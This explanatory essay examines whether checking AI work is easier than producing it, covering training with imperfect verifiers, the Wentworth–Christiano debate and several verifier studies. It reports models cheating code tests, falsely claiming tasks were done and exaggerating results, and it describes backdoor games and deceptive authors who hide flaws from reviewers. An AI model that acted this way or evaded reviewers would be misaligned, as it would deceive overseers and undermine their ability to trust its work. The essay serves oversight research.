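On the ZebraLogic puzzles, the check never rejected a correct answer, but before training it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from Qwen3-4B and 44% of those from the larger Qwen3-8B. Of the answers it accepted, 73% were wrong for Qwen3-4B and 77.5% for Qwen3-8B. These figures imply that about 19% of all Qwen3-4B answers were correct, compared with 27% of the accepted ones, a verifier gain of about eight points.

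The ordinary training method in the comparison is GRPO. The model writes 16 answers to each puzzle, and GRPO makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the check accepts 12 of the 16 answers but only three of those are correct, GRPO reinforces the nine wrong answers as strongly as the three correct ones.

Xu and colleagues propose a method called NOPO, which penalises rejected answers and gives accepted answers no reward. For each rejected answer, the training program tries to reduce

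(2/β) × log(1 + *r*<sup>β</sup>)

where *r* is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a setting, here 0.1. The penalty pushes hardest against answers that are still likely, and weakens as *r* falls. At *r* = 1 the push has strength 1, and it drops to one half when *r* reaches about 1/59,000. That is a smaller change than it sounds, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. For a 5,000-token answer, lowering each token's probability by about 0.2% is enough.

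Penalising a wrong answer doesn't identify a better one. If the check rejects all 16 answers, training might only replace one kind of failure with another. NOPO therefore multiplies the penalty by the share of the 16 answers that the check accepted, and accepted answers affect training only through this share. If the check accepts four, each of the 12 rejected answers gets a quarter of the full penalty. If it accepts none, the model learns nothing from that puzzle.

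The table shows the percentage of ZebraLogic puzzles for which at least one of 16 answers was correct. The w-Reinforce method gives the reward for accepted answers one-tenth the weight of the penalty for rejected ones.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 56.3 |
| GRPO | 74.4 | 60.6 |
| w-Reinforce | 75.0 | 59.4 |
| NOPO | 79.4 | 66.3 |

NOPO did best with both models. With Qwen3-8B, the same penalty without weighting by accepted answers reached 61.9%, so much of the advantage over GRPO came from the weighting. The percentages match whole numbers of puzzles out of 160, so NOPO would be ahead of GRPO by eight puzzles with the smaller model and nine with the larger. Another training run could change differences of that size.

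GRPO also improved on the untrained models, even though most of the answers it rewarded were wrong. A likely reason is that correct answers always passed the check, so favouring accepted answers over rejected ones also made correct answers more likely.

The measure in the table favours a model that produces varied answers, since only one of the 16 has to be correct. To benefit, a user would need some way to recognise the correct one, which this check can't provide. On the CodeContests programming benchmark, the better method depended on the number of attempts. The training check there ran only a few of the available tests. Qwen3-4B solved 37.2% of problems in one attempt after GRPO and 26.9% after NOPO, but with 512 attempts it solved 48.5% after GRPO and 67.0% after NOPO. Xu and colleagues published no single-attempt results for ZebraLogic, so it isn't clear which method would be better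 there for someone who wants just one answer.

The study also trained and tested the models on the same ZebraLogic puzzles, although training never used the correct answers. Programming was the only area where it tested whether the improvement carried over to new problems, and there NOPO did best on every new benchmark.

Without ZebraLogic's stored solutions, a developer would see only how many answers passed the check. A rising pass rate could mean that the model was solving more puzzles or formatting its wrong answers better. On CodeContests, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose after GRPO but fell from 20.7% to 16.6% after NOPO. The researchers didn't report this figure after training on ZebraLogic, where the check misses far more wrong answers.

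NOPO depends on reliable rejections, which a format test guarantees but a language model doesn't. For a set of olympiad problems, the model being trained checked its own answers and was told to reject one only if it found a specific error. At least 95% of its rejections were correct, but it caught only 9% to 13% of wrong answers. With this checker, NOPO scored 0.9 points above GRPO for the smaller model and 0.5 points below it for the larger. Other language models reject correct answers much more often. When GPT-4 judged graph colourings with the original prompt, about a quarter of the colourings it rejected were correct, so training on those rejections would have penalised correct answers.

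## How far puzzle results carry over to other work

A satisfying assignment is easier to check than to find. Researchers disagree about whether the same holds for research, software and other work that people want to hand over to AI systems. The more widely it holds, the more we can learn from puzzle experiments about overseeing that work.

### The case that checking is usually easier

Jan Leike argued that checking is easier than solving across a very wide range of tasks in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a 2022 essay about OpenAI's plans. He proposed building an AI system to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, while people concentrate on judging its results. This saves effort only if judging research takes less work than doing it. His examples include formal problems such as satisfiability, spectators who can tell who is winning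 a game they play badly, and shoppers who can compare smartphones they couldn't build.

Leike's most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

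Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because the conference rejects most papers. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree 62.5% of the time. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement means that each committee would reject about 46% of the papers the other accepted. Two committees can also agree because they share a mistaken belief. Leike's claim that checking is easier covers only the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

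He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. This is a good reason to think experts can judge such work to some extent, but we can't infer from it how many wrong solutions they would accept.

Wei is more specific about which tasks are easy to check. People must agree on what a good solution is, a check must take seconds, and many checks must be able to run at once. The result of a check must closely track the quality of the solution, and there must be a way to rank solutions. Satisfiability easily meets the first four conditions. Counting violated clauses also gives a ranking, though an assignment that violates one clause may be far from any solution.

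Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check, because developers can train on it. This prediction gives little reassurance about tasks that are hard to check, which are the ones that need scalable oversight. Wei adds that people can make checking easier by preparing, for example, an answer key or a set of tests. This preparation takes work, and tests cover only the failures that their author thought of. One of his examples is a website like Instagram, which he says any layperson can quickly check. A layperson can see that photos load but can't tell whether the site keeps every private message private.

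### The dispute between Wentworth and Christiano

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to the general principle that checking is easier than solving. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so an advantage for checking within NP is no evidence about problems outside it. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, or eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it halts. Writing a satisfiable formula was also easier than checking one, though checking was slow rather than impossible.

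Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, replied that a supervisor doesn't need to judge every possible program. If it isn't clear whether a program halts, the supervisor can ask for a simpler one. He compared this to asking someone for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to judge, but the supervisor could ask for a taller one. Another commenter pointed out that a program without loops or recursive calls obviously halts, so an honest programmer can easily meet the request.

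Wentworth answered that borderline cases are only part of the problem. Checking is also hard when a claim covers every possible input, as "this software is secure" does, and especially when the author wants to deceive the supervisor. Such an author would submit something that looks obviously fine, so the supervisor would have no reason to send it back.

Christiano replied that a second AI system could look for the flaw. Finding a security hole may take weeks, but once someone points it out, the supervisor can often confirm it quickly by running the attack. He asked for examples of holes that remain hard to confirm even then. Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples was very weak evidence that they were rare, because people would usually fail to notice one. He suggested looking in a contest for obscure code. He also took the unreliability of juries as a sign that people often can't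 confirm a flaw in an argument even when a lawyer shows it to them, though another commenter suggested other reasons why juries go wrong. Christiano answered that people could look for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, which would turn the disagreement into something researchers could measure. He had looked at some entries in a contest for innocent-looking malicious code and found that laypeople could easily recognise the trick once someone pointed it out.

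In the terms of the puzzle literature, a security hole is a witness that refutes the claim "this code is secure", just as a satisfying assignment refutes the claim that a formula is UNSAT. Christiano's argument gives the supervisor a way to confirm refutations, but it doesn't provide a short certificate for code that is secure. One commenter asked what happens once people have fixed the flaws the AI pointed out and it finds no more. Whether the code is then safe depends on how many flaws the AI misses. If the code has ten flaws and the AI finds each with 90% probability, independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one remains after a single pass. Three independent passes reduce that to about 1%. But if an author has hidden a flaw where this AI never looks, further passes won't help.

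Wentworth is right about the general principle. Puzzle results aren't evidence against it, because researchers choose puzzles whose answers are easy to check exactly. Christiano is also right that supervisors have more options than the halting example suggests. They can refuse work they can't follow, require a certificate where a short one exists, and use other systems to search for errors.

How much protection this gives depends on how much harm a miss does. Christiano says delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. A supervisor with a 30% chance of catching each attempt would catch at least one of ten attempts 97% of the time, which is useful if each fraud does limited damage. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks this safety margin. An overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

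In the 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike proposed a way to measure how many flaws a reviewer misses in real work. An experimenter takes a real answer, adds a subtle flaw, and randomly shows the reviewer either the original or the altered version. This is the same idea as planting errors in a puzzle solution. In an earlier experiment of this kind with text summaries, AI-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws. An audience member pointed out that a reviewer may learn to recognise signs of tampering instead of the error itself. Flaws added on purpose may also be easier to find than those that authors overlook.

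### What puzzles have that other work may lack

A puzzle comes with a complete written rule, and any answer that obeys the rule is correct by definition. A testbed therefore can't show what happens when a supervisor applies the stated criteria perfectly but the criteria leave out something important. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from alignment research. Researchers can't safely test an advanced AI system by putting it in a situation where it could cause serious harm, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about the advanced system. A checker could confirm every number in such a study without noticing that the test measured the wrong thing. An experimenter can imitate this by hiding a rule from the checker, as with the checker that skipped clause 5, but only because the experimenter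 knows the missing rule.

Leike's response is to make more of the research measurable. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he lists several areas with usable measures, including automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour from another. For other areas, he suggests writing a rubric and refining it until it is hard to game. But he reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team spent a good part of 2025 on them. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks with known labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a judge reason add little. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith similarly distinguishes empirical alignment research, which resembles normal science and which people have a good record of judging, from conceptual research, which is harder to judge.

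Errors in a puzzle are also local. One violated clause shows that an assignment is wrong, and even the deepest questions in the yielding study took at most 16 clues to settle. But a research report can reach a false conclusion from parts that are all correct. Suppose a safety report combines five tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If all five rely on the same mistaken assumption, it could be as high as 10%. The individual results would be the same in both cases, so a report that wrongly treated the tests as independent would err only in how it combined them. Bowkis and colleagues consider combining evidence one of the most important hard tasks in judging safety, and expect the problem to get worse when copies of one model produce most of the evidence. A satisfiability testbed can't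 show this failure because nobody has to weigh the clauses against one another.

The third built-in feature is that the page contains everything the checker needs, so puzzles don't reveal failures that come from ignorance. Leike gives the example of training code written by a malicious AI system. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret input sets off. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible could read every line carefully and still approve the code. Lu and colleagues found lower verifier gains on knowledge questions, which suggests the same weakness.

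Finally, the wrong answers in most testbeds are honest mistakes or the result of random changes, so the measured false acceptance rate may be too low for an author who wants a wrong answer approved. A checker that reads 50 random clauses misses a single violation equally often, whoever wrote the answer. A checker that always reads the first 50 clauses does just as well when violations are placed randomly, but an author who learns this can always put the violation in a later clause, and a testbed without such an author won't reveal this difference between the checkers.

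An AI system can produce misleading work without a secret plan. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that exaggerate what they have done and play down problems, mostly on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests of its code 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had completed the task in 29% of samples. An exact checker exposes such behaviour in puzzles, which is useful for measuring it, but a human reviewer of other work has no such checker.

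### Adding an opponent

A testbed can include a misleading author if the experimenter adds an opponent. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treat oversight as a contest between a guard and a usually stronger system that tries to get past it. They first tested their model of skill on a modified version of Nim, in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count and the first to reach 21 wins. A player can win by finishing each turn on 1, 6, 11 or 16, because whatever the opponent then adds, the player can add enough to make the two turns total five.

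The researchers had language models of different general ability write programs to play the game, then played the programs against one another. Skill at the game was flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once the programs had found the winning method. An experimenter can adjust an opponent's skill, and the winner is never in dispute. However, neither player proposes an answer for the other to accept or reject, so the game tests the mathematics of contests between unequal players rather than checking.

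Another of their games is closer to oversight. One model adds a backdoor to a short program, and a second model inspects the code. The first model wins if its code passes the original tests, gives a wrong output on an input the model chose, and escapes the inspector's notice. More capable attackers won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors escaped notice no more often than those of weaker attackers. Engels and colleagues caution that many of the backdoors were obvious to people, and that real attacks can spread across many files.

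### Mathematics, knowledge and everyday reasoning

Zhou and colleagues provide the broadest test outside puzzles. They used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 problems in ordinary-language reasoning. Each of 15 models answered every problem 64 times, and the average success rate measured the problem's difficulty. For each problem, each model then checked eight sampled answers from every model, four correct and four wrong where possible.

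False rejections rose with problem difficulty, while false acceptances rose with solver strength. These results support the practice in puzzle testbeds of reporting the two error rates separately and varying the puzzle independently of the source of wrong answers.

The link between difficulty and false rejections may not carry over to puzzles with witnesses, because it arose partly from checkers solving the problem again and making mistakes. A model that checks a satisfying assignment clause by clause doesn't need to solve the formula. If two formulas have the same number of clauses but one is much harder to solve, the model's false rejection rate should be about the same for both. Researchers could test this prediction on a puzzle testbed.

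Models that were better at solving problems weren't always better at checking answers. Zhou and colleagues scored checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing gives 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, a checker's score rose steadily with its ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, the score levelled off at about 65%, and on hard ordinary-language problems, checkers did worse than guessing. If the same is true of research, a supervisor can't count on a better model to judge the hardest cases.

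A good checker could make up for a weak solver on easier problems. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 beat the 9-billion-parameter version by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

### Checking steps in a proof

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, studied work closer to research. They gave 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for more than a short final answer, to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 of the solutions, with 1,860 steps in total. Mathematicians marked each step, counting it as wrong if it contained an error, relied on an earlier error or lacked enough justification. They judged 1,080 steps (58%) correct.

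The researchers then tested whether checking was easier than solving by having each of the three models judge the steps in its own solutions. For nearly all problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. The researchers concluded that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing it.

The comparison favours checking more than it appears to, because it uses plain accuracy. A checker can match the solver's score by accepting every step, and beat it by rejecting more wrong steps than correct ones.

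A model can judge more steps correctly than the solvers got right and still miss most of the errors. Llama 3.3 70B's published scores on the full set imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the wrong ones. At those rates, it would judge about 61% of the steps correctly, compared with the 58% that the solvers got right. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three models in the comparison, accepted about 56% of the wrong steps in the full set.

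GPT-5's balanced accuracy of 86.5% on individual steps is much better evidence that a strong model can check this kind of work. Many of the other 28 checkers did poorly, and the weaker ones accepted nearly every step. Pandit and colleagues describe a case where Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and a model acting as checker accepted the step. No line contradicted a rule, so the checker had to notice that something was missing, which is harder to test with a satisfying assignment.

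Longer reasoning made gpt-oss-20B better at checking, raising a score that combines its two error rates from about 60 to 71. Taking a majority vote among as many as 16 quick checks barely changed the score. This result is relevant to the idea of searching for flaws until none remain, because repeated searches help only to the extent that they miss different flaws.

### When models check worse than they solve

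*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with models often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks. This held across several benchmarks and model families, on tasks that included multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they often missed a small error in an otherwise correct solution. They judged more accurately when given explicit criteria.

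This and the *Hard2Verify* result can both be true because a checker's accuracy depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers it judges. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of problems and, as a checker, accepts every correct answer and rejects 40% of wrong ones. When it checks its own answers, 94% of its verdicts are right, so checking looks easier than solving. When the same model checks equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, only 70% of its verdicts are right, so checking looks harder.

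The kind of wrong answer also matters. A study that uses nearly correct solutions will probably find more false acceptances than one that uses a weak solver's attempts.

### Recognising facts

Checking a fact is often easier than recalling it, for a reason unrelated to search. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, using ten wordings of each. They then asked the models either to supply the answer or to judge a proposed one. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

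After training that updated a fact, the models stopped giving the old answer, but when asked to judge it, they still accepted it along with the new one. The training had taught them that the new answer was true, but not that the old one was false. A supervisor who asked only about the old answer would see the models confidently approve it.

The researchers found similar gaps in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If it rejected its own mistakes at the same rate, 87% of the answers it accepted would be correct, a verifier gain of 37 points. But the wrong scores came from the researchers, not the model, and Kawada and Kellis found that models are more likely to accept mistakes they often make themselves. The true gain could therefore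 be much smaller.

More reasoning effort made little difference to GPT-5.4's overall accuracy on these questions, whereas in 3-SAT most models could judge assignments only when they wrote out their working. A model can check a 3-SAT assignment clause by clause, but there are no such steps for checking a basketball score. The model has to rely on recognising the score, and if it has learned a false one, it can't discover the error from the question.

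Davidson and colleagues call the advantage computational for puzzles and factual for facts. They add a third kind, aesthetic, for cases where someone can recognise good writing but not produce it. A person reviewing a research paper may need all three to test its calculations, recall earlier findings and judge whether the question is worth asking. Puzzle results bear mainly on the computational kind.

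### What each study counts as checking

| Study | What the model judges | What the researchers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Whole solutions by 15 models, half of them correct where possible | Problem difficulty and the strength of solver and checker |
| Pandit and colleagues | Single steps of its own proofs, in the usual proportions of right and wrong | The share of those steps that are correct |
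| *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* | Proposed solutions, including nearly correct ones | Its accuracy at solving the same tasks |
| Davidson and colleagues | A single proposed fact, with right and wrong answers weighted equally | How often it can supply the fact from memory |

These studies mostly compare accuracy, whereas Leike's original argument was about effort, such as 12 hours of reviewing for 1,000 hours of writing. Checking can be easier than solving by one of these measures and harder by the other. Expert mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the *Hard2Verify* solutions, including several rounds of review, or at least two and a half hours per solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro took no more than about 15 minutes to write one. Checking may still have been easier for the mathematicians than solving the problems on their own, but a supervisor with the same standards would need at least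 ten hours to check what the model could write in one hour.
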